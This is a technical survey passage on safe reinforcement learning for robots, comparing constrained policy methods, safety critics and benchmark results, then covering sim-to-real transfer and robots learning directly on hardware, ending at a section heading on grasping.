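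The penalty rises only after the robot has exceeded the budget. If λ started at zero in this example and the robot kept taking 40 unsafe steps per trial, the shortcut would stop being attractive only after five updates. With batches of 30 trials, the size Ray and colleagues used for Point and Car, the robot would take 6,000 unsafe steps over those five updates. The penalty also stays too high for a while after the robot becomes safe, so the number of unsafe steps per trial tends to swing above and below the budget.

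Starting with a high multiplier only partly solves the problem. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 for a simple robot, the robot stayed within its limit but earned much less reward. The multiplier also falls while the robot is behaving safely, and may be too low when the robot learns something new. Their simulated ant stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose sharply.

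A refinement called PID control adjusts the multiplier based on the current excess and how fast the cost is rising, as well as the accumulated excess. Tomilin and colleagues found that it had fewer violations during training than the plain method on every task where either method had any.

### Small steps and a weak guarantee

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed, tries to keep every policy within the budget during training. Before changing the policy, it predicts what the new one would cost. From the current policy's trials, it estimates the cost advantage A_c(s, a), which is how much more cost follows from action a in state s than from the current policy's average action there. It then looks for the policy π with the highest predicted reward that satisfies two conditions:

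J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d

D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

Here π_k is the current policy, and E is the average over the states that π_k visits and the actions that π would take in them. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The trust region is the set of policies within δ of the current one.

CPO needs the trust region because its data come from the old policy. If the new policy turns left where the old one turned right, the robot may enter a corridor full of hazards it has never seen. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, notes that the predicted reward has the same value and slope as the true reward at the current policy. The prediction is therefore accurate for small policy changes but can be wrong for large ones.

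Even if CPO solves this problem exactly, the new policy can exceed the budget. Achiam and colleagues prove that its cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. But if a step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never be more than 100, so in this case the theorem rules nothing out.

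The practical algorithm adds further errors. It treats reward and cost as linear in the network's weights, which is accurate only near the current policy, and estimates their slopes from a limited batch of trials. It then uses the same batch to check the proposed policy, and takes a smaller step if the policy fails. If the robot is already so far over budget that no allowed step can bring it back, the next update ignores reward and only reduces cost, but like the Lagrangian penalty, this correction comes after the harm has occurred.

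In the 2017 experiments, CPO stayed close to its limits while a Lagrangian method often overshot. Ray and colleagues found the opposite on Safety Gym. They report averages over the 18 tasks relative to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard on-policy method that ignores cost. TRPO is a similar method that uses a trust region.

| Method | Final reward | Final excess over budget | Cost rate during training |
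|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Ray and colleagues blame CPO's approximation errors and infer that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones. However, they left out the original method's learned predictor, which added cost to states likely to lead to danger. Achiam and colleagues had found that this predictor almost completely made up for the approximation errors, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to CPO. Ray and colleagues also did only three training runs per task.

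The Lagrangian methods removed about 98% of PPO's final excess, but their robots still took about a quarter as many unsafe steps during training as PPO's. The budget permitted some of those steps. The results were worse for Doggo, which earned essentially no reward with PPO and a Lagrangian penalty, yet took 22% as many unsafe steps as it did under PPO alone.

### Better final scores

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark with more robots, speed limits and realistic camera images, and tested 16 algorithms. On six tasks with speed limits, the Lagrangian version of PPO had 98% less cost than PPO and 45% less reward. On 20 navigation tasks, the Lagrangian version finished within the cost limit on 14, compared with 8 for CPO, which supports the earlier ranking. But a robot can often satisfy a safety limit by doing very little, and on six of those 14 tasks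 the Lagrangian version earned less than a tenth of PPO's reward.

Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each run lasted 500 million steps, which would take a robot making ten decisions a second about 19 months. PPO with a Lagrangian penalty finished within budget in 23 of the 24 cases but earned the most reward of any safe method in only two. P3O, which increases its penalty when the robot breaks a limit, earned the most in eight cases but was safe in only 17.

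P3O also learned fastest of the four methods whose training was analysed, and it had the most violations on nearly every task. On a task where a humanoid must walk below a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot during training was larger than the budget itself, although it finished within the budget. Two of the other three methods also exceeded the budget during training here but met it by the end.

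These rankings depend partly on tuning. On a box-pushing task, three methods earned rewards of between 25 and 34. Reducing the setting that controls how far PPO can change its policy in an update raised their rewards to about 81, and they overtook the previous leader. Rankings are also less reliable with fewer runs. Tomilin and colleagues found that the margin of error on a final score was about 40% of the mean with three runs and 22% with five.

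They call safe learning from images largely unsolved, but they did not test any world models. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) had obtained much better results on the easier Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a world model that predicts cost as well as reward. One version plans each movement much as TD-MPC2 does, by simulating hundreds of 15-step action sequences. It favours the sequences with the highest reward if enough of them stay within the budget, and those with the lowest cost otherwise.

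A faster version skips this search and trains a policy inside the world model with a Lagrangian penalty. After 2 million steps on five image-based tasks, its reward was similar to that of LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, and its final cost was 94.3% lower. On a simulated racetrack, it averaged 0.43 units of cost per trial, with a reward of 25.3. DreamerV3, which ignores cost, averaged 56.36 units, with a reward of 32.2.

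The robot can make many of its mistakes inside its world model, but the model first has to learn from mistakes made in the environment. SafeDreamer starts with data from a random policy, and on the racetrack it needed 1.5 million steps to bring the cost close to zero. On image-based tasks, Huang and colleagues set the cost budget to 2 instead of zero because of errors in the world model. The model can predict a small cost even for a perfectly safe state, so a planner with a budget of zero might reject every action.

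*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) set the cost budget to zero on 11 simulated tasks, without using a world model. The final policies' average cost was at most 0.03 per trial, while earlier methods sometimes had major violations. *CAPSULE* (2026) also reports far fewer violations than earlier methods, but counts them in ten separate test trials after each update. These trials measure how safe each policy was, but exclude any violations that occurred while the robot was collecting its training data.

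### Predicting danger before acting

A penalty based on whole trials cannot stop a robot that is about to make a mistake. A safety critic can, because it estimates the risk of each action before the robot takes it. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one with the equation

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 if state s violates a limit and 0 if it does not. A violation ends the trial. If γ_risk is 1, Q_risk is the probability that the robot will violate a limit at some point in the trial. A smaller γ_risk gives less weight to distant dangers. If a crash is certain in k steps, the estimated risk is γ_risk to the power k, so with γ_risk = 0.9 and an alarm threshold of 0.3, an accurate critic gives 11 steps' warning. For an arm making ten decisions a second, that is just over a second.

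Recovery RL uses this warning to switch between two policies. The task policy, trained to earn reward, proposes an action at each step. If the action's estimated risk is below the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a recovery policy, trained only to reduce risk, chooses a different action. The task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action below the threshold.

The task policy must also learn from these interventions. Suppose it proposes a hard push and the recovery policy lifts the plug instead. The program records the hard push as the action and the lifted plug as the result, so the task policy learns that proposing a hard push doesn't bring the plug closer to the socket. If the program recorded the lift as the action, the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might keep making it.

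Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods on six simulated tasks, where it traded violations against successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. It was three times more efficient than the next best method on a physical surgical robot that had to steer around obstacles using camera images. This is good evidence for separating the two policies, but an engineer cannot predict the number of collisions from a relative measure.

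The critic cannot learn about danger from safe experience alone. If the data contain no violations, c is always 0 and every target is γ_risk times another of the critic's estimates. With γ_risk = 0.9, an initial estimate of 0.5 everywhere shrinks to 0.45, then 0.405, and on toward zero, so the critic ends up rating even fatal actions as safe.

Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore give the critic examples of violations before the robot starts learning. People can stage these under controlled conditions or take them from the robot's earlier work on other tasks. The examples don't have to show successful attempts at the task. For the plug task, an engineer might press an old plug against a spare socket, or label any force above 15 newtons as a violation even though damage begins only at 20.

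Storing experience also reduces the number of accidents needed for learning. Ray and colleagues point out that model-free methods without a replay buffer must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them, whereas a method with a buffer can learn from the same accident many times. In either case, the critic predicts danger reliably only when the danger is similar to the examples it was trained on.

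### When a violation does no damage

Violation counts are not comparable between benchmarks that continue a trial after a violation and those that end it. In Safety Gym, a robot can drive through a hazard and continue the trial, incurring a cost of 1 for each step inside the hazard. In Recovery RL's tasks, a violation ends the trial, so a robot that would have spent 50 consecutive steps in a danger zone records one violation instead of 50.

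The costs are also a poor measure of severity. In Safety Gym, nudging a vase and hitting a pillar both have a cost of 1. *SB-TRPO* (2025) lists leaving a permitted area and exceeding a speed limit among the violations in its Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and either could be harmless or disastrous on a real robot. A training run with 250,000 unsafe steps would break 250 robots if one unsafe step in 1,000 broke the robot, but the same run might be acceptable if unsafe steps only scratched the paint.

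Counts are still useful for comparing methods on the same task, as long as a method that ignored the limit would exceed it. PPO ignores cost but still finished within budget on two of the easiest tasks in Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, so finishing within budget on those tasks is not evidence that a safety method works. Simulation also favours methods that need thousands of violations to learn, because the robot is always intact for the next trial. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that results from their benchmark may not carry over to complex safety-critical applications.

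### Rare disasters within an average budget

Almost all of these benchmarks limit only the average cost, so the arm that crushes the socket for 50 steps in one trial out of a hundred would still meet a budget of 0.5. Batches of 30 trials make this worse, because 74% of them would contain no crushed socket, and a Lagrangian method would reduce its penalty after each of those.

Risk-sensitive methods limit the cost of the worst trials instead. *TRC* (2023) combines a trust region with a limit on conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. For the arm, the worst 5% of trials have an average cost of 10 and the worst 1% average 50, so a budget of 0.5 would rule out this policy at either level. But the learner still has to see or predict some of the rare bad trials before it can estimate their cost.

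Another approach, Sauté, applies the budget to each trial separately. It gives the policy the remaining budget as an input and changes the reward so that exceeding the budget is no longer advantageous. This addresses the objection to averages, but in Tomilin and colleagues' tests Sauté met even the average budget in only six of 24 cases.

Limits on every step are stricter still. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to satisfy such limits with high probability. Its theory would require very small updates, so the practical version takes larger ones inside a trust region. Approximation errors can again lead it to propose a policy that breaks the limits, so it checks for this and shrinks the update when necessary. Benchmarks based on total cost may misjudge such methods. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which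 treats safety as surviving each step, cautions that failing to match a total-cost budget does not mean its approach has failed.

When the budget is exactly zero, the two kinds of limit are equivalent, because costs cannot be negative and an average of zero therefore means that violations have probability zero. Showing that a policy meets such a budget is harder. The highest average cost in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* is 0.03 per trial over 1,500 trials of a hopping robot, or about 45 units in total. If each unsafe step cost 1, that total could come from 45 trials with one unsafe step each or from a single trial with 45. Even 1,500 trials without a violation would leave a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.2% on the failure rate, or one trial in 500.

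## Training in simulation and moving to a physical robot

Simulation lets a policy collect trials much faster than it could on a physical robot, though it does not reduce the number of trials needed. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a typical current run, in which a small two-legged robot learned to walk. In about two hours, one GPU simulated 4,096 copies of the robot, each walking for 40 minutes of simulated time. Together they supplied 491 million control steps of data to the same policy. A single physical robot running at 50 control steps a second would need nearly four months of uninterrupted walking to collect that much data.

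In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used 64 GPUs and 920 other machines for several months to give a simulated hand about 13,000 years of practice. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) ran both the simulation and the learning on one GPU, which avoided the slow copying of data between processors. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on stairs and rough ground in twenty minutes. An earlier policy for rough ground took 120 hours to train.

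Simulating thousands of robots also makes it easy to adjust the difficulty. Rudin and colleagues assigned each robot a type of terrain and a difficulty level. A robot that walked past the edge of its terrain moved up a level, and one that covered less than half the commanded distance moved down. On stairs, the step height rose from 5 centimetres at the lowest level to 20 centimetres at the highest.

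### Why PPO suits a fast simulator

Most of these projects use PPO, an on-policy method that discards its data after a few updates. For each recorded action, PPO computes the ratio ρ between the new policy's probability of choosing it and the old policy's. It also estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. It then maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

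where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, PPO gains nothing by making a successful action more than 20% likelier than before, so one lucky batch cannot change the policy much.

In the two-legged robot's training, each batch contained 98,304 steps, and PPO made 20 updates with it. REDQ, which makes 20 updates per step, would have made almost 2 million. Making so many updates per step would save a lot of data on a physical robot, but this simulator produced about 68,000 steps a second, and REDQ could not have made its updates fast enough to keep up.

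Adding more simulated robots eventually stops helping. For a fixed batch size, more robots means fewer consecutive steps from each, and PPO needs several rewards in a row to estimate how good an action was. Rudin and colleagues found that learning got worse below about 25 steps per robot, or half a second of walking.

In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) says he thinks better algorithms than PPO exist, but that PPO remains popular because researchers have no agreed way to rank algorithms from benchmark results.

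*Squint* (Almuzairee and Christensen, 2026) may be one of those better algorithms, at least for robot arms with cameras. It adapts soft actor-critic, an off-policy method, to 1,024 simulated arms and makes one update for every four steps. It shrinks each camera image to 16 by 16 pixels, which speeds up training and lets a replay buffer of a million steps fit on the GPU. After 15 minutes of training per task on one consumer GPU, Squint succeeded in 96% of simulated trials across eight tasks, compared with 60% for PPO. The two were close at lifting a can, but PPO stacked cubes only 5% of the time. Almuzairee and Christensen attribute the difference to Squint's reuse of data. They tuned Squint on these tasks, though, so PPO's disadvantage may be smaller elsewhere.

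### From a physics model to a physical robot

Building a simulation starts with a model of the robot's shape, masses and joints, mostly taken from design files. Motors are harder to model. The joints of the legged robot ANYmal, for example, contain springs and respond to commands with a delay. To simulate them for *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues recorded less than four minutes of leg movement and trained a small network to predict each joint's torque from its recent positions and speeds. When the robot later walked, the network's predictions were off by an average of 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for a model of an ideal motor that responds instantly.

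This difference determined whether the robot could walk. With policies trained using the ideal motor, the real robot's legs shook violently and it fell before completing a step. The same happened with policies trained using a set of equations that the researchers had spent more than a week tuning.

The next stage is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary whatever they cannot measure exactly, in the hope that the real robot falls within the range. Hwangbo and colleagues trained on 30 versions of ANYmal, with masses varied by up to 15%. Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground and shoved the simulated robots every ten seconds. Simulated images also need to be randomised. Akkaya and colleagues trained a network to estimate the orientation of a Rubik's Cube from simulated images. Without randomisation, its error was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images, which is about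 as bad as random guessing. With randomisation, the error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

Choosing how widely to vary the simulation's properties is difficult, because a narrow range may exclude the real robot's values and a wide one slows learning. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice. Their program starts with a single simulated world based on measurements of the real robot hand. It repeatedly sets one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. The program widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly. The researchers wanted a policy that could cope with almost any conditions. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although gravity in the laboratory was always 9.8.

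"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" also tests its method, which automatically sets the ranges over which simulator settings are randomized, on a simpler task. In this task, the hand turns a block to as many as 50 target orientations in a row. A policy trained with manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. With automatic ranges and the same training time, the averages were 40.5 and 13.3. Much longer training with automatic ranges raised the average on the real hand to 32.

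A policy with memory can infer which of these simulated worlds it is in, so it can do better than a single compromise for all of them. In simulation, the hand's first turn of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later turns, which settled at around four seconds. When Akkaya and colleagues erased the policy's memory partway through, the hand slowed down again and then recovered its speed.

Simulators also contain information that no real sensor provides, such as the exact position of an object or the friction under each foot. In privileged training, part of the learning system uses this information. The simplest version gives it only to the critic, because the robot doesn't need the critic after training. The policy receives only the data that the real sensors will provide.

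Another version first trains a "teacher" policy with full information, then distils it into a "student" policy that uses only the sensors on the real robot. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe this for walking robots, where the student learns from a history of joint angles and body motion. The student can use this history to infer what it cannot measure directly. For instance, if a foot slides further than it should, the ground is probably slippery. In DAgger, a common form of distillation, the student controls the simulated robot and learns to choose the action the teacher would have taken at each step.

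Distillation can fail when the student policy has to search for objects. Almuzairee and Christensen's arm had only a wrist camera, so the policy had to move the arm to bring objects into view. A teacher that is given every object's position never makes such movements. Students trained with DAgger succeeded in 53 of 80 real trials, compared with 73 of 80 for Squint, which learned directly from images.

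Deployment often requires further adjustments. Almuzairee and Christensen reduced each movement to 15% of its simulated size and tripled the number of decisions per second, so the real arm moved at a little under half its simulated speed. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a controller on the robot that corrects the motors' torques about a thousand times a second to make up for inaccuracies in the simulation of the motors.

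### How well the policies transferred

| Robot | Simulated experience | Training time | Result on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube hand (2019) | About 13,000 years | Several months | 6 of 10 trials with 15 face turns, 2 of 10 with 26 |
| ANYmal (2019) | About 250 million steps | About four hours | Ran at 1.5 metres per second and got up from 9 of 9 falls |
| Figure 02 humanoid (2025) | Years | A few hours | Ten robots walked with the same policy |
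| Squint arm (2026) | 1,024 arms in parallel | 15 minutes per task | 73 of 80 trials over eight tasks |

In the Rubik's Cube experiment, ordinary software worked out the solution, and the policy only had to carry out the moves. Sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned. When the system relied on cameras alone, the hand completed the shorter sequence in two of ten trials and the full sequence in none.

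The full sequence had 43 manoeuvres, because the hand also had to turn the whole cube over. If every manoeuvre was equally reliable, a 20% success rate for the sequence means each one succeeded about 96% of the time. Long tasks therefore need very reliable steps, even when the robot has practised for 13,000 simulated years. The 20% figure is also very uncertain, because two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

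ANYmal's results were stronger. Hwangbo and colleagues' policy ran 25% faster than the robot's previous record and followed speed commands more accurately than the best existing controller. The policies still worked after more than three months, even though the robot had gained about 2 kilograms and one new drive had a spring three times as stiff. The robot recovered from all nine falls, but with so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 28% (95% upper confidence limit).

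Figure's ten walking robots are good evidence that one policy can work despite small differences between robots of the same design, but the company gives no success rate or count of falls. On the real arm, Squint succeeded 73 times, ordinary soft actor-critic 65 times and PPO 50 times. Squint's lead over PPO is too large to be luck, though its lead over soft actor-critic might be.

### Where the gap comes from

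The sim-to-real gap is largest where small errors in the simulated physics have large effects, and contact is the worst case. The simulator that Akkaya and colleagues used lets solid objects overlap slightly when they press together, which makes the calculations fast and stable. Their simulated Rubik's cube jammed until they rounded the edges of its pieces by 1.4 millimetres. If a plug has only a fraction of a millimetre of clearance, an error of that size could determine whether it goes in.

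Friction and weight are hard to simulate because a robot often handles objects that nobody has measured. Cables and packaging also bend in ways that simple models don't capture. Images are another source of error. Almuzairee and Christensen found that even slight changes in lighting made their real arm perform worse, and its successes fell from 73 to 58 when it was trained without varied colours.

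The gap between simulation and the physical robot can also widen after a successful transfer. When Akkaya and colleagues retested a block-turning policy from an earlier project, it averaged 4 successes, down from 18.8. They suspect that changes they had since made to the robot hand and its surroundings caused the drop.

All this helps explain why walking has transferred better than handling objects. A walking robot can rely on joint and motion sensors, and it mostly touches the ground. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, notes that Figure's approach works less well for many other tasks. In TWIML AI's podcast episode *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026), Nikita Rudin says that even walking is far from solved and that cameras make transfer considerably harder.

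RL can make these errors worse because it favours whatever earns the most reward, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Choosing the highest of several noisy critic estimates causes the same problem. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026), a robot hand learned to push a ball in simulation. The policy struck the table hard and trapped the ball in a way that only the simulated physics allowed. It scored well in simulation but was unsafe to run on the real hand.

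### Keeping to actions learned from real data

Yu and colleagues' method, SCORE, prevents most such tricks by starting from a policy that learned from human demonstrations on the real robot. This base policy turns the robot's observation o and a random input z into an action:

a = π_base(o, z)

Different values of z give different actions, some better than others. SCORE leaves the base policy unchanged and uses PPO in simulation to train a second, small policy that chooses z, which would otherwise be random. The robot can then pick the best of the actions the base policy can produce, but it is limited to that set, called the base policy's support.

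An older approach penalises the new policy for differing from the base policy. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base policy to the new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base policy inserts a plug slowly 90% of the time and quickly 10% of the time. If the new policy always inserts it quickly, the penalty is infinite, because the new policy never makes the slow movement that the base policy often makes. If the new policy instead uses a trick that works only in the simulator 10% of the time, and keeps the old mixture otherwise, the penalty is only 0.11. The penalty therefore strongly discourages dropping the slow movement but barely discourages the trick. SCORE's restriction discourages the trick and lets the new policy drop the slow movement.

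Yu and colleagues tested SCORE on eight tasks with a real multi-fingered hand, including pouring out a ball and picking up a credit card. SCORE raised the average success rate from the base policy's 37.8% to 89.9%, while the best competing method reached 59.5%. SCORE also finished in 36.8% fewer steps than the base policy. On the task of picking up a cube, they also tried five penalty strengths. A weak penalty produced a dangerous movement, and a strong one preserved the base policy's mistakes. The best of these succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 100% for SCORE.

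The version that produced these results also adds a small correction to each action, which can move the action slightly outside the support. A stricter version without the correction did somewhat worse but still beat the other methods.

SCORE cannot teach a skill that the base policy lacks. A policy that had learned to grasp bottles could learn to pick up a carrot because it sometimes pinched the neck of the bottle, but one that had learned to grasp cups could not. Demonstrations of mistakes helped for the same reason, by giving SCORE more ways of recovering to choose from. When 40 of the 110 cube demonstrations showed a person missing or dropping the cube and trying again, SCORE's success rose from 40% to 100%, although the base policy did no better.

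### Rebuilding a real task in simulation

SCORE also depends on a simulator that resembles the robot's workplace. Yu and colleagues built theirs from scans of the real scene, an approach called real-to-sim-to-real. Engineers recreate one real task in simulation and then vary it, rather than build a general simulation and hope it covers the real task.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial system that records the robot, its sensors, the objects and demonstrations of the task, and reconstructs them as an interactive simulation. One check is to run the same sequence of actions in the simulation and on the physical robot, without corrections, and compare how the objects move. The system then varies the lighting, clutter, physics and camera position to create thousands of versions of the task.

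World Labs reports that policies trained this way need no real-world training data and can work for hours on physical robots. The simulator itself, however, is built from real recordings. World Labs also reports that tests in its simulations predict which policies will do better on hardware, which would save many of the hundreds of real trials needed to compare two policies. But a simulation that reproduces a recorded movement may still be wrong about actions that nobody recorded, such as a harder push, and a policy is likely to try such actions during RL training.

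### Where robots should practise

Researchers disagree about how much of a robot's learning should happen in simulation. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, which first imitated huge amounts of human text and then became more reliable through RL. Robots would first learn from demonstrations and then practise in simulated copies of real tasks. Vedder thinks it is untenable for people to keep correcting a robot on every new task until it is reliable.

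The best argument for training in simulation first is that RL needs a lot of practice, which engineers may have to repeat whenever they change the reward or the robot. A simulator can repeat it overnight. SCORE's results support Vedder, because its policies improved greatly with no additional trials on the real robot.

Sergey Levine of the robotics company Physical Intelligence puts more weight on real experience. In his conference talk *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, he discusses robots that keep improving on the job. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that once robots are useful enough to deploy, they can learn from the experience they gather, which makes them even more useful.

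The main reason to learn on the robot is that simulated practice cannot correct the simulator's own mistakes. If a real cable is stiffer than any simulated one, another million simulated trials will not reveal it, but a few real ones might. The guarantee that Wagenmaker and colleagues restate implies the same, because its limit on lost reward depends on the simulator's error and not on the amount of simulated practice. According to readers discussing an essay by Levine, he also argues that more capable models get better at telling simulation from reality, so less of what they learn in one carries over to the other. One reader objects that physical robots may not produce enough trial-and-error data to learn much within weeks or months.

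These arguments mostly concern different stages of learning. Squint had a perfect success rate at reaching for objects in both simulation and reality, so practice on the robot could not have raised it. It stacked a cube on a can in 81% of simulated trials but only six of ten real ones, and some of those failures may come from errors that only real contact can reveal. Learning most of a skill is cheaper in simulation, and fine-tuning on the robot can then address what remains. The amount of fine-tuning needed depends on the task, and is likely to be greater for inserting a plug than for walking across a floor.

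### Fewer accidents, but no certificate

Simulation greatly reduces the harm done during learning. Levine told the AI company Imbue that a robot starting RL from scratch in someone's home would probably break the window, the dishes and then itself. In a simulator, 4,096 walkers could each fall ten times while learning, almost 41,000 falls in total, and nothing would need repair.

A robot may learn to land hard in simulation because hard landings don't damage it there, so engineers have to add penalties for such behavior to the reward. Hwangbo and colleagues needed about a week to develop ANYmal's policy for getting up after a fall, largely because it was harder to write penalties for violent impacts and collisions with fragile parts than to get the robot to stand up.

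A good safety record in simulation applies only to the situations simulated. Yu and colleagues give the example of an arm reaching for a light bulb in a simulation that omits a barrier in front of it. The direct route that always succeeds in simulation would hit the barrier every time in reality. Domain randomisation would not help unless someone had included barriers. Figure acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots.

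A physical robot still needs protection after its policy has been trained in simulation. Akkaya and colleagues trained their policy on thousands of years of simulated practice, but they still set the maximum torque of each motor in the real robot hand manually, because their automated methods were worse at keeping the hand from breaking.

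## Learning from scratch on physical robots

Some robots have learned on their own hardware without a simulator, demonstrations or a pretrained policy for the task. The experience they needed ranges from 17.5 seconds for balancing a pole to about 800 hours for grasping unfamiliar objects. Better algorithms explain some of this range, but differences between the tasks explain more.

### From a pole on a cart to a walking robot

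In 2011, Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published PILCO, a model-based method that produced one of the oldest results and still one of the fastest. With it, a motorised cart learned to swing up a hanging pole and balance it after 17.5 seconds of interaction. PILCO fits a Gaussian process, the kind of model that SafeOpt uses, to the recorded movements. When it predicts the effect of a new policy, it carries the model's margin of error forward from each step to the next, so uncertain predictions aren't treated as reliable. The task suits this approach because four numbers describe the state (the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole) and every step provides feedback on how far the pole is from its target. Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, so later researchers mostly used neural networks.

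Robohub's *model based reinforcement learning with neural network dynamics* describes a small six-legged robot that learned to run along set paths, using a neural network model of its dynamics trained on 17 minutes of mostly random movement. In *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019) at Google taught a four-legged robot to walk with only 4.5 minutes of data. They built knowledge of leg movements into the robot's actions, which also made exploration safer.

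Learning to walk without predefined leg movements took longer. Haarnoja and colleagues trained the Minitaur, a simple four-legged robot with two motors per leg, with soft actor-critic (SAC). According to *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022), the robot needed 160,000 control steps, or about two hours, and people reset it by hand.

Smith and colleagues then reduced this to 20 minutes on a more complex robot, the Unitree A1, which has three motors per leg. They trained it four times on foam tiles and once each on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. It learned to walk in all eight runs, within roughly 20,000 time steps each. At 20 time steps a second, that is 17 minutes of data, and resets and other overhead added about three minutes. On the tiles, the robot inched forward after five minutes and took large, unsteady steps after ten. After fifteen, it had settled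 on a more cautious gait that kept it upright. Eight successes in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31% (95% upper limit).

An earlier policy for the same robot was trained on 1.2 billion simulated steps, 60,000 times as many as Smith and colleagues used. But that policy could walk on many kinds of ground without further training, whereas Smith and colleagues trained a new one for each surface. Learning on the robot takes far fewer steps when the robot only has to walk on one surface.

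### How engineering shortened the search

Smith and colleagues used existing algorithms and credit much of their result to how they set up the task. They kept each joint within 0.2 or 0.4 radians (11 or 23 degrees) of a default pose. In simulation, the robot made no progress without these limits. If each of the 12 joints could otherwise move through a range four times as wide, the limits would leave about one in 17 million (4¹²) of the possible poses. A more crouched default pose also led to fewer failures on the real robot.

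The reward was simple and arrived at every step:

r = r_v − 0.1ω²

Here r_v is 1 while the robot's forward speed is between the target and twice the target, and falls towards 0 outside that range. The second term penalises the turning speed ω. At first, Smith and colleagues measured forward speed relative to the robot's own body. The robot learned to dive, because a robot falling on its head is moving quickly in the direction it faces. They fixed this by counting only movement parallel to the ground.

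Outdoors, the robot also had to measure its own reward because there was no tracking system to measure its speed. Its onboard speed estimate was consistently too low, but the robot still learned to walk. Such errors can do more harm when the reward depends on a single event. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) trained a small humanoid to dribble a football into a goal. Errors in its estimate of the ball's position could produce rewards for goals that never happened, so they counted real goals separately.

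The learning algorithm ran on a laptop and made 20 critic updates per step while the robot kept moving. In simulation, SAC with 20 updates per step took about 30,000 steps to reach the target speed, and REDQ took about 5,000 fewer. Rescaling the signals inside the critic worked better still and needed less computation than REDQ's ten critics. These savings were useful, but whether the robot learned at all depended on the joint limits.

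Smoothing the motor commands reduces the strain that sudden changes put on the motors, but Smith and colleagues found that a smoothing filter slowed learning. With a filter, as with a delay, the next state no longer depends only on the current state and action.

### A second route to walking

Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, used the same model of robot but trained the policy inside a learned world model. They accepted the filter to protect the motors. The robot started on its back, rolled over within five minutes, stood up about twenty minutes later and walked after an hour. When the researchers then pushed it with a pole, it learned within ten minutes to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

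The reward had five parts: one for being upright, three for the positions of the hips, shoulders and knees, and one for walking speed. Each part counted only while all the earlier ones were at least 70% satisfied. The robot therefore received some reward for rolling over long before it could walk.

SAC learned only to roll over in the same hour. Smith and colleagues' robot did learn to walk with a modified SAC, but its task was easier. It started on its feet, with restricted joints, and a ready-made policy stood it back up after each fall, whereas Wu and colleagues' robot spent about 25 minutes of its hour learning to get up. The two results show that a robot can learn to walk quickly with or without a world model, but they do not show which algorithm is better, because the tasks differed and Wu and colleagues report only one run of this experiment.

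### Why grasping took hundreds of hours

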